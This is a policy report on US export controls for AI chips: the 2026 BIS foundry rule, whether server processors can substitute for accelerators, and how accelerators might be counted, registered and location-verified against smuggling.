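BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, removes steps 3 and 4 for designers located in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It also removes them for designers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in any of these places. Location and parent are separate conditions, as the National Law Review explains, so a factory has to check both. For example, neither a Chinese-owned designer in Germany nor an independent designer in Singapore can use steps 3 and 4.

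| Where the designer or its parent is | Can become approved | Can be authorized | Can use a transistor count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, groups A:1 and A:5 | Yes | Yes, with the time limit above | Yes |
| The five named countries | Yes | No | No |
| China and the rest of group D:5 | No | No | No |

The rule also adds a license requirement for 3A090.a chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized, wherever the factory sends them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israel, which has many chip designers but is outside the groups that qualify for authorized status. An Israeli company with a new accelerator would need either BIS's approval or a license for each export from the factory, even if all its customers were in the United States.

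### Phones, televisions and cars

For a Chinese designer, the new test is effectively whether the chip is made on a 16-nanometer or newer process. If it is, the factory needs a license to send it to China. Xiaomi's phone processor would have passed the transistor-count test before November 19, but Xiaomi can no longer use that test.

The change is most abrupt for older processes. A 16-nanometer process fits about 29 million transistors per square millimeter, so the largest die a lithography machine can print has about 25 billion. Any single-die chip made on that process would have passed the transistor-count test if a suitable company packaged it. Chips from the affected countries can no longer pass that way. This explains why a rule about AI accelerators now threatens the supply of chips for televisions and cars, a threat reported in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*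 (Morales, 2026).

TSMC has paused shipments to both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checks them, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). TSMC hasn't confirmed this. Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026) cites a similar Financial Times report, which says Samsung has also suspended some deliveries and both companies are applying for licenses. The Financial Times expects BIS to grant the licenses for consumer chips, though the wait could cause considerable delays.

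BIS could have spared most of these products by keeping the count test for small chips without HBM. But Groq's accelerator would also pass that test, and a split design could too. Factories have no easy measurement that separates a phone processor from a small accelerator, so BIS had to choose between delaying phones and trusting customers it considers risky. It could still have set a lower limit for the older processes, where a die needs a lot of area to be fast. That would have let small television and car chips through at little risk.

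The revised test depends more on knowing who owns the designer. A front company in Taiwan that hid its Chinese owner could still claim authorized status until the end of 2026. After that, it could claim the status for 180 days after applying for approval. The factory's main protection against such a company is the questionnaire, which relies partly on what the customer discloses.

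## Whether server processors can do the work of AI accelerators

Server processors can replace AI accelerators for small language models and for work that can wait. Training one of the largest models on them is much harder. By a simple count, it would take 4 to 12 times as many server processors as H100s, and network delays would raise that number. Controls on accelerators depend on this gap, because a buyer who could do the same work on server processors wouldn't need a controlled chip. AI companies need server processors even when they have accelerators, because AI agents do much of their work on server processors. In 2026, manufacturers can't supply enough of them.

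### Training with 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a developer wants to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, starts to apply at about this size. At six operations per weight per token, it is enough to train a model with 500 billion weights on 33 trillion tokens. The number of chips is

**chips = 10²⁶ / (7.78 million seconds × peak throughput × utilization)**

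where utilization is the share of its peak that a chip sustains over the whole run. Meta reported about 40% when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s. According to *Democratizing AI* (2025), an earlier training effort on Frontier, a US supercomputer with AMD GPUs, reached at most 30%.

The 40% assumption is generous for server processors. *DualPace* (2026) cites measurements of 20 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a fourth-generation Xeon and 40 trillion on a Xeon from the 6980P's generation, both using the matrix units (AMX). *CoX-MoE* (2026) puts the older chip's peak at about 144 trillion, so it reached 14% of its peak. The newer chip reached 15% if it was as large as the 6980P. The table therefore includes a second row for the Xeon at the measured speed.

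| Chip | Sustained speed (trillion/s) | Chips | Power (MW) | Purchase, with servers | Cost of 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at 40% | 396 | 32,500 | 41 | $1.7 billion | $110 million |
| Xeon 6980P, AMX at 40% | 105 | 123,000 | 110 | $4.2 billion | $280 million |
| Xeon 6980P, AMX as measured | 40 | 321,000 | 290 | $10.9 billion | $740 million |
| EPYC 9996 at 40% | 33 | 385,000 | 416 | $13.4 billion | $910 million |
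| Xeon 6980P, AVX-512 only at 40% | 13 | 981,000 | 880 | $33 billion | $2.2 billion |

The last column spreads the purchase price over four years and adds the cost of electricity, as in the earlier cost comparison. The same job would take 14,300 B200s and 26 megawatts of power.

These sums would stop most companies but not a determined government. Supply isn't an absolute obstacle either. The market research firm DIGITIMES counts 28.4 million server processors shipped in 2025, according to UDN's *Agentic AI重塑AI基礎設施 明年伺服器CPU出貨量將突破4,800萬顆*, so 385,000 would be 1.4% of that year's shipments. But most of those are much slower than an EPYC 9996, and a buyer would have to outbid cloud companies for the fastest ones.

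### What the network adds

Training does not keep speeding up in proportion to the number of chips, although the simple count assumes it does. Each training step uses a batch of text, and beyond some size a larger batch barely improves the adjustment to the weights. If the largest useful batch for this model is 30 million tokens, the run needs 1.1 million steps and has 7 seconds for each. Once the batch reaches that size, adding chips only divides it into smaller pieces. Each H100 would get about 920 tokens per step, and each EPYC would get about 78.

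The model is also too large for one chip to train, so suppose that 64 chips share each copy. The EPYCs then form about 6,000 groups, and each group handles 5,000 tokens per step. Two kinds of traffic follow:

- **Between groups.** Each processor holds 16 gigabytes of gradients and has to average them with its counterparts in other groups. It sends 31 gigabytes, which takes 1.25 seconds over a 200-gigabit port.
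- **Within a group.** If the 64 processors split every layer, they have to combine partial results about four times per layer. With 120 layers and 18,000 numbers per token, each processor sends about 170 gigabytes per step, which takes 6.8 seconds.

Adding 7 seconds of arithmetic would bring the step to about 15 seconds and the run to more than six months. Software can overlap some of the traffic with arithmetic, but the processors have little time to spare.

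The group could instead work like an assembly line, with each processor handling about two layers. This requires far less traffic, but each group would have only 5,000 tokens to work on, roughly one long document, so most of its processors would be idle at any moment. The H100s would form only about 500 groups, so each would have 59,000 tokens to work on. They could also split layers among the eight chips in a server, where NVLink is 18 times as fast as the 200-gigabit port.

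A buyer could install faster ports in the EPYC cluster, but would need 385,000 of them and enough switches to connect them. More chips also mean more failures. If each chip failed once every ten years on average, the H100 cluster would have a failure every 2.7 hours and the EPYC cluster every 14 minutes. Each failure can force the whole run to restart from its last saved state.

### Supercomputers without accelerators

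*Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes Fugaku-LLM, a language model that researchers in Japan trained on server processors alone. They trained it on 380 billion tokens, using 13,824 of the Fugaku supercomputer's 158,976 nodes. The model has 13 billion weights, so the run took about 3 × 10²² operations, less than a three-thousandth of 10²⁶.

Fugaku is unusually well suited to the job. Each node has one A64FX processor with 32 gigabytes of HBM and can send 40.8 gigabytes per second into the network, according to *CORTEX* (2024), a paper on brain simulation. Yet the processor's 16-bit peak is only 12.3 trillion operations per second. Together, the 13,824 nodes have the same peak speed as 172 H100s. At 40% utilization, all of Fugaku would take slightly more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

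China's new Sunway supercomputer is faster. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) lists 102,400 nodes, each with a processor that can do 55 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Their combined peak equals that of 5,700 H100s. At 40% of that peak, the machine would take about 17 months to do 10²⁶ operations. Sustaining 40% would be difficult, because each group of 256 nodes shares 48 links to the rest of the machine. If every node sent data out of its group at once, each could send at less than a fifth of its full speed.

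Sunway shows that a country can assemble a lot of computing power without importing accelerators. But although it is one of the largest machines of its kind, it can do the work of fewer H100s than a mid-sized AI company might rent. The same study tested the LX2 processor, whose cores have circuits for 8-by-8 matrix operations. If designers of supercomputer processors keep adding such circuits, the next machines could be considerably better at training.

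### Running models on server processors

Inference is a more realistic use, and companies already run small models on server processors. Some of these models sort or label text rather than write it. *Efficient INT8 Inference of Small NLP Models on Server CPUs* (2026) tested models of this type, including DistilBERT. Using 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers multiplied throughput by 1.9 to 2.6 on an older Xeon without matrix units and by 4.2 to 5.8 on a newer one with them. A company that uses such a model to filter comments has little reason to buy an accelerator.

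Server processors can also run small chatbots. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark, a server with two Xeon 6787P processors ran Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Lenovo Press reports 776 tokens per second when the server had all the work at the start, and 282 when requests arrived over time and the answers had to meet deadlines. If the pair costs as much to own as two Xeon 6980Ps, a million tokens cost about $0.76 in the first case and $2.09 in the second.

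Lenovo sells these servers, and in a separate paper Lenovo Press argues that a "GPU-or-nothing" approach adds unnecessary cost for such models. Intel also recommends its Xeon processors for smaller language models. Intel was the only company to submit server-processor results to the 2025 round of MLPerf, so buyers had no AMD processor results to compare with Intel's.

Processors are useful for larger models only when the work can wait. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) ran a medical model with 27 billion weights on two consumer PCs whose graphics cards had too little memory for it. The faster PC took 18 seconds to start answering, then produced 2.36 tokens per second. A 300-token summary would therefore take almost two and a half minutes, and a clinic could summarize about 200 patient records in an eight-hour night. The slower PC would manage about 50.

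Matrix units speed up inference far more when a processor serves many users at once than when it serves one. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that AMX sped up 16-bit inference by 1 to 4% with small batches and by hundreds of percent with large ones. This fits the rule that memory bandwidth limits inference with small batches, while arithmetic limits it with large ones. *DualPace* compared a 12-core Xeon with an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU. The Xeon was up to nearly a hundred times slower at matrix work without AMX, and roughly ten times slower with it.

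Long prompts widen the gap because they add arithmetic. Suppose a company answers a million questions an hour with the 70-billion-weight model from earlier sections, and each question has a 2,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer. At the speed limits calculated in those sections, the company would need 29 B200s, 265 Xeon 6980Ps or 540 EPYC 9996s. The Xeons would cost about 6 times as much per hour as the B200s, and the EPYCs about 12 times as much. Real systems would need more of each chip, but even a thousand processors is an ordinary purchase for a cloud company. Controls on accelerators make a service like this more expensive but don't prevent it.

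The newest model designs reduce how much a processor must read for each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them per token. A model with 500 billion weights at 8 bits needs the memory of three B200s but fits easily into one server's ordinary memory. If each token uses 20 billion weights, an EPYC 9996 could generate up to 82 tokens per second for one user. The advantage shrinks when the processor serves many users at once, because their tokens need different experts and it has to read most of the weights. *CoX-MoE* divides the work on such models between a GPU and a Xeon with AMX, which needs fewer accelerators but still needs some.

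### The commodity-hardware argument

Some critics of compute governance say it overlooks commodity hardware, meaning processors anyone can buy new or second-hand. The case for controlling accelerators depends on advanced AI needing them. If better software let ordinary processors do the same work, a regulator watching only accelerators would miss AI work done on the processors already in data centers all over the world.

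The best-known evidence for this view is SLIDE, a training method that Beidi Chen and colleagues at Rice University presented in 2019. For any given input, most units in a neural network contribute almost nothing. SLIDE uses hashing, a quick way of looking up similar items, to find the units likely to matter, and computes only those. The lookups involve many branches and scattered memory accesses, which suit a CPU. On an Amazon product-matching task, a 44-core server trained the network 3.5 times as fast as an Nvidia V100 GPU. A later version, developed with Intel, was up to 7 times as fast.

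That network had one small hidden layer and 670,000 possible outputs, so SLIDE could skip a lot of arithmetic. Language models have many wide layers, and developers haven't adopted SLIDE for them in the seven years since. They do use mixtures of experts to skip arithmetic, but in large blocks, which leaves matrix multiplications that accelerators handle well. A new algorithm could still favor processors, but the record so far suggests that developers will look for a version that runs on accelerators, because those are the chips they have.

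The other reply is that training on processors costs more. In the 10²⁶ example, processors that have AMX or are as fast as the EPYC cost 2.5 to 8 times as much as H100s for each run, before counting any network delays. A developer limited to processors would therefore do less training with the same money, while its rivals would move on to newer accelerators. A cluster that draws hundreds of megawatts is also hard to hide.

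Chinese developers are more likely to turn to other substitutes than to server processors. Huawei's Ascend 910B has a third of an H100's peak throughput, more than the Xeon with AMX, and developers can also smuggle accelerators or rent them abroad. Server processors would matter for large training runs only if controls blocked most of these options, which they have not done. The critics have a better case on inference, because the extra cost is modest and no single buyer needs an extraordinary number of chips.

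### How much processor time agents need

An AI agent alternates between an accelerator, which runs the language model, and a server processor, which carries out the actions the model chooses. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) timed five agent workloads on two systems with different GPUs. On one system, a summarizing program running on the server processor took 55% of the total time in one question-answering test and 48% in another.

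In a chemistry test with large molecules, calculating the molecules' shapes took 85% of the time on one system and 88% on the other. Doubling the GPU's speed would have shortened the job by at most about 7%. But with medium-sized molecules, the language model took more than half of the time on both systems. The processor time an agent needs therefore depends heavily on its task.

Tasks can also queue when there are too few cores. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) cites earlier work in which a question-answering agent responded 13 times as fast with eight cores as with two. It also describes processors and GPUs that are underused for long periods between short bursts of near-full load. Better scheduling might meet part of the demand without more chips.

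### From eight GPUs per processor toward one

The research firm TrendForce expects AI companies to install many more processors for each GPU. Its *AI Inference Era* (2026) says that the ratio of processors to GPUs in inference clusters is rising from 1:8 toward 1:1. UDN's *TrendForce：預估2027年 Server CPU 出貨年增破40%* reports a later, more cautious forecast, based on companies' rack plans and growth trends, that the ratio is moving toward 1:2 or even 1:1. A data center with 40,000 Rubin GPUs would have 5,000 processors at 1:8, 20,000 at 1:2 and 40,000 at 1:1.

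This is a forecast for one type of cluster. Hardwareluxx's *Intel profitiert mehr und mehr und präsentiert Partner* credits the ratio to TrendForce and adds that it varies greatly with the workload. People sometimes attribute the forecast to Intel, which reports demand from agents. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack already has one processor for every two GPUs. The system builder who spoke to Martin said his business customers were not yet building data centers for agents that need a 1:1 ratio, so the shift seems to be mainly among the largest cloud and AI companies.

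The forecasts of total shipments also point up, by different amounts:

| Forecaster | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, all server processors | up 31% | up more than 40% |
| DIGITIMES, processors for AI servers | 5.3 million, up 41% | 9.8 million, up 84% |
| DIGITIMES, processors for general-purpose servers | 28.7 million, up 16% | 35.3 million, up 23% |

DIGITIMES expects a total of 48.6 million server processors in 2027, about 3.4 million more than the sum of its two categories. General-purpose servers would still take almost three-quarters of the total, whatever the remaining processors are for. Some of those servers will run AI agents' programs, so the AI share may be higher than these figures show.

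Revenue is a poor guide to the number of chips shipped. Hardwareluxx reports that Intel's server-processor shipments rose only 9% in the second quarter of 2026, while revenue in its data-center and AI division rose 59%. Higher prices and more expensive models probably account for much of the difference. Intel said it could supply only half of the processors customers wanted, so shipments understate demand. However, customers in a shortage may order more than they need.

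New suppliers are entering the market. According to Topology Research Institute's *New CPUs Driven by Agentic AI* (2026), Nvidia introduced a rack of Vera processors without GPUs on March 16, 2026. Nine days later, Arm announced its own server processor, the AGI CPU. The British company had until then licensed designs to other chipmakers.

Chinese buyers are trying to secure their supply of server CPUs. *Intel, AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese clients* (Khaleej Times, July 2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, describes the terms. Most of the agreements cover about a year and fix the quantity but not the price, and some customers have discussed two years or more. Intel had earlier warned Chinese customers of waits of up to six months for some products. Buyers who accept an open price presumably expect the shortage to last or have few good alternatives.

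### Server processors as a point of control

This evidence could mean that governments have gained a new point of control. If agents can't work without server processors, restricting those processors would slow the use of AI even where accelerators are available. Supply is also concentrated. TrendForce estimates that x86 processors, mostly from the US companies Intel and AMD, made up nearly 90% of the market in 2025.

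US export rules already appear to cover a few processors. In 2024, CSET compared chip datasheets with the export thresholds and found 13 Intel Xeons that appeared to need a license or the NAC exception, which requires notifying BIS. Tesla's D1, a chip for AI training, and three Tachyum processors might have needed a full license. CSET was unsure whether BIS meant to cover these chips.

The opposite view is that processors are too general to control. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, told Reuters in June 2026 that a ban on processors for AI would be nearly impossible, because thresholds for speed or memory bandwidth would not single them out as they do GPUs. "They would have to limit everything," he said, according to The Standard's *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip*. Haas has a commercial interest in the matter, since he had just announced the Chinese company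 ByteDance as a customer for the AGI CPU.

The numbers support him anyway. The rules cover some Xeons because of their matrix units, which an agent running a database search doesn't use. AMD markets the EPYC 9996 for agents, and its TPP of 1,337 is far below that of a gaming GPU. A limit on the number of cores would cover it, but would also cover the same chip in a hospital or a bank. A buyer also wouldn't need the fastest model. An agent's searches and programs mostly run independently, so two Xeon 6980Ps can do roughly the work of one EPYC 9996 without a fast link between them. A larger number of old processors would also work.

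Restrictions on particular buyers are more practical, because they don't require a technical line between AI processors and others. The US government could refuse to license the sale of any server processor to a named AI company. That company would also lose processors for its ordinary business, and it could turn to Chinese suppliers. TrendForce expects new processors from Huawei and Alibaba to reach volume production in 2027, though the rules for chip factories could delay Alibaba's if the company depends on TSMC.

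## Whether AI accelerators can be counted and traced where server processors cannot

Analysts can estimate how many accelerators and server processors manufacturers have shipped. Only the accelerator count roughly indicates how much AI work the world can do, because most server processors run websites, databases and payrolls. Accelerators are much harder to trace after the first sale than to count. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably moved about 3% of the world's accelerator capacity into China.

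### The four properties

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing hardware is governable because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by few suppliers. These properties could let governments see who has computing power, influence who gets it, and enforce rules on its use. The argument concerns high-end AI chips and changes when applied to server processors.

Large AI systems are detectable because they need thousands of chips, a big building and a lot of electricity. Large data centers full of server processors are just as easy to detect, but finding one reveals little about AI, and power density no longer reliably distinguishes them from AI data centers. A few dozen chips of either kind are easy to hide.

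Excludability means a supplier can refuse to deliver a chip. ByteDance and Alibaba recently applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without action, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk. A government could also refuse server processors to a buyer, but for most purposes the buyer could use older or slower ones instead.

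Quantifiability depends on how closely a chip's specifications reflect the work it will do. An accelerator's peak throughput is a fair first guide because its owner bought it for arithmetic. The Xeon 6980P, a server processor, has a 16-bit peak eight times higher with its matrix units than without them, but neither figure matters much when the chip runs a web server.

Supply is concentrated for both accelerators and server processors, since a few companies make nearly all the advanced dies and memory. Two of the four properties therefore clearly favor accelerators: buyers can't easily replace them, and their specifications are informative about AI.

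### How many of each exist

The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. About half were Nvidia's, and these provided more than 66% of the computing capacity. The count starts in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others, but sales have grown so fast that earlier chips would add little. Manufacturers shipped 28.4 million server processors in 2025 alone, according to DIGITIMES.

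The buyers differ even more. A few cloud and AI companies order accelerators by the hundred thousand. Server makers such as Dell resell many server processors to ordinary businesses, so Intel and AMD don't necessarily know who ends up with them. If a third of the server processors shipped in 2025 went to organizations that bought 50 each, there would be about 190,000 such organizations.

Chip designers rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates most of them from revenue and prices. Nvidia reported $111 billion of revenue from computing products between February and October 2025. At $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, that would be 2.8 to 4.4 million chips. Epoch AI narrows this range by splitting each quarter's revenue between chip models and giving each model its own price range. For Google's TPUs, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and for Huawei it relies on other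 analysts.

Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's shipments can be checked against the company's own figures. Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 6 million Blackwells, excluding China. The Blackwell figure amounts to 3 million chips, because he was counting dies and each chip has two. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is within 3% of Nvidia's, partly because the two errors offset each other. Estimates for other companies are less certain. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most 90% ranges is about twice the bottom.

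It is hard to estimate the number of server processors sold from revenue because their prices vary so much. Intel's data-center division took in $7.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that came from server processors, it would mean about 520,000 chips at $14,000 each or 2.9 million at $2,500 each.

### H100-equivalents

Adding up different accelerators as if they were equal would be misleading, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents:

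**H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip / peak 8-bit speed of an H100)**

The speeds are dense figures. Google's seventh TPU generation is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Here is the same calculation for other chips in this report:

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
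| H100 | 1,979 | 1 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 2.3 |
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 |
| Xeon 6980P, AMX | 524 | 0.26 |
| EPYC 9996 | 167 | 0.08 |

The world's stock of AI accelerators at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power that is easy to confuse with the figure of 20 million chips. The two numbers happen to be close because chips slower than the H100 offset the B200s and other faster ones.

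Server processors would add little to this total. If the 28.4 million shipped in 2025 averaged a quarter of the speed of an EPYC 9996, they would amount to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the accelerator stock. The figure could be several times higher if many of the processors have matrix units, but most will never run a language model.

The unit's main weakness is that it ignores memory. It ranks the Xeon above the H20, and it counts one H100 as almost seven H20s, although the H20 generates text faster than the H100, as calculated earlier. Epoch AI has started to address this with an index for inference that also includes memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A regulator worried about inference would therefore get very different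 estimates from H100-equivalents and from the new index.

Any count also goes out of date quickly. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

### Estimating one country's stock

China is the most studied case and probably one of the hardest. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up four sources of computing power:

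| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Most of the first row comes from sales data. For example, Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s. Each counts as 0.15 of an H100, so together they make up 224,000 H100-equivalents, almost half of the row. Much of the evidence for Chinese chips comes from company reports. The other two rows, which are based on press investigations, court cases and simulations, account for most of the error.

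The total's range runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. That would be right if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would be closer to 2.2 to 4.0 million, with the top still nearly twice the bottom.

A second ChinaTalk estimate, worked backward from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared notes only after finishing, but estimates this uncertain could still agree by luck. In November, ChinaTalk used a new model to revise one important figure, the share of China's computing power it attributes to rented chips, from more than a third to about a fifth.

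A reader of the April article pointed to an official Chinese figure of 1,590,000 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second) for the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit numbers, close to the table's 1.8 million without the rented chips, but only 800,000 if it is for 8-bit numbers.

### Customs and power data

Customs records can also help locate chips. Epoch AI has combined them with domestic production data and finds that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Ten percent of 20 million H100-equivalents would be 2 million, which roughly matches the ChinaTalk estimate for chips inside China. ChinaTalk also used Epoch AI's data for several of its figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates would be.

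Customs codes can't isolate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs because they cover all processors, memory and computer assemblies, according to World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*. A crate of web servers and a crate of H100 servers can have the same code, though the second costs far more. Analysts therefore have to infer a shipment's contents from prices, routes and other evidence.

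Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal more. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If the $3.2 billion difference were all B200 servers at $45,000 per chip, it would amount to about 71,000 chips, or 160,000 H100-equivalents. But trade records can also differ without smuggling, such as when goods pass through a third country.

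A site's power capacity gives an upper limit on the number of accelerators it can run. An AI data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators, so a 100-megawatt site could run 50 megawatts of them. That is 71,000 H100s, or 50,000 B200s, which are equivalent to 114,000 H100s. An analyst who knows the power but not the chip model could therefore be off by 60% in estimating the site's computing capacity, or entirely wrong if the building holds server processors.

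Adding up known sites gives a lower limit on a country's total, since analysts will miss some. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the data on Chinese clusters as a lower limit because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

### How many accelerators escaped the controls

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of the computing power located in China. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would be the majority of China's AI computing power.

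The training run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example needed 32,500 H100s for 90 days. At the median estimate, the chips could support 20 such runs at once if they were in large clusters, though many are probably scattered among small buyers. Epoch AI puts the number of chips at about 466,000, which would fit into 58,000 servers with eight chips each, a modest amount of cargo.

Other estimates, including ChinaTalk's in the table above, are lower, but their ranges overlap with this one. Publicly reported cases alone come to almost 300,000, although courts haven't yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China.

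Nvidia knew how many chips Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had bought, but this didn't establish where they were. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia inventoried the company's sites, it found servers with about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, since chips can be in storage or in transit.

No similar estimate exists for server processors because smuggling them is mostly pointless. China can buy nearly all of them legally.

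### Registers

A chip register would record each accelerator's serial number, owner and location, and every sale would require an update. Anyone who inspected Megaspeed's sites could compare the serial numbers there with the register and identify each missing chip. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international version of such a register.

It would be technically feasible to register either kind of chip. A register of 20 million accelerators would be smaller than many countries' car registers, and one of server processors would have perhaps 130 million entries if processors last five years. But an entry for a server processor would be much less useful than one for an accelerator. A regulator who found that 50,000 server processors had moved from Malaysia to China would learn almost nothing about AI. Thousands of schools and clinics would also have to report every server they replaced.

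The United States has no general register of AI accelerators. The closest thing is the monthly reporting under the November 2026 rule, which covers certain chips on their way to the first buyer but not when they are resold.

If Malaysia discloses its GPU imports as planned, analysts could subtract recorded exports and compare the remainder with the chips at known data centers. A large gap would suggest where to investigate. A dollar total that included gaming cards would add little to existing customs data, but unit counts by model and importer would come close to a register of chips for one important country.

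### Location verification

A register depends on honest reports, so some proposals add a way for the chip itself to prove where it is. The version that uses pings (short signals sent over a network) works roughly like this:

1. A trusted computer in a known place, such as Singapore, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The trusted computer checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

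No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply 2 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore and can't appear to be in Malaysia. Slow networks only make a chip appear farther away than it is.

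The location check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts the key in a computer near Singapore. A smuggler can also keep the chip offline. The owner would then have to explain why it wasn't responding, and somebody would have to follow up. Even a perfect check wouldn't reveal that a company in Beijing is renting a chip in Malaysia, because it shows only where the chip is.

Much the same method could work for server processors, since many of them also contain secret keys. But there would be little reason to check where they are as long as almost anyone is allowed to buy them.

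Whether Nvidia can add tracking to its accelerators is disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could add it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

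Nvidia has since voluntarily taken a step toward tracking. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the company will require its neocloud customers (companies that mainly rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track where processors are for US government audits.

### The legal position in late 2026

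As of early December 2026, no US law requires accelerators to have location verification. The Chip Security Act would move the US closer to such a requirement. Leaders in both houses of Congress have approved attaching it to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but it has not yet passed this one.

Reports differ on whether the Chip Security Act requires location tracking. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites a congressional statement that the act would require location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the version a House committee passed 42–0 in March does not require location tracking or remote shutdown.

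*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version of the bill that defines a "chip security mechanism" to include software, hardware and physical measures. Periodic audits at the buyer's site and ping-based verification would both count. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and would have up to a year after the law took effect to require one for exported accelerators.

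Rehman, who isn't a lawyer, objects that the audits only have to be periodic. An operator that knows the date can borrow chips for the count or remove anything incriminating before inspectors arrive. This seems a serious weakness because the servers are easy to move, but the Commerce Department could fix it by ordering unannounced visits.

Tips from insiders might locate some chips without any new technology. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026 and sent it to the House. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information.

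### Privacy

Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring computing power could threaten personal privacy and leak commercial or strategic secrets. The risk depends on what the monitor sees. A register or a ping reveals a chip's location and owner but not the work it does. The location and owner of 10,000 B200s in a data center are mainly a commercial secret, which the government could be required to protect. Monitoring the workload would be far more intrusive, and Sastry and colleagues suggest research into methods that would reveal as little as possible.

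The paper's recommendation to leave out small-scale AI and non-AI computing also helps, because a register of data-center accelerators would then exempt most individuals. A register of server processors would have no such natural limit and would include newspapers, doctors and political parties that run their own servers.

### Cost to sellers

Chipmakers worry about the expense of tracking and about losing customers who don't want it. The expense should be small for accelerators. A $20,000 inspection would add $2 per chip at a site with 10,000 B200s, each worth about $35,000. At a clinic with a single server processor, the same inspection would cost more than the processor.

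Customers might still object to a chip that reports to a foreign government. Accelerators are now so scarce that sellers could probably replace customers who refused, but replacing them would be harder if supply caught up or another country offered good accelerators without tracking.

Losing sales to smugglers is also a cost to sellers, though they can hardly complain about it openly. Legal sales in the China region matter less to Nvidia than they did. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, its revenue there from less advanced chips was $2.4 billion, about 2% of its total revenue.

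### Chinese production

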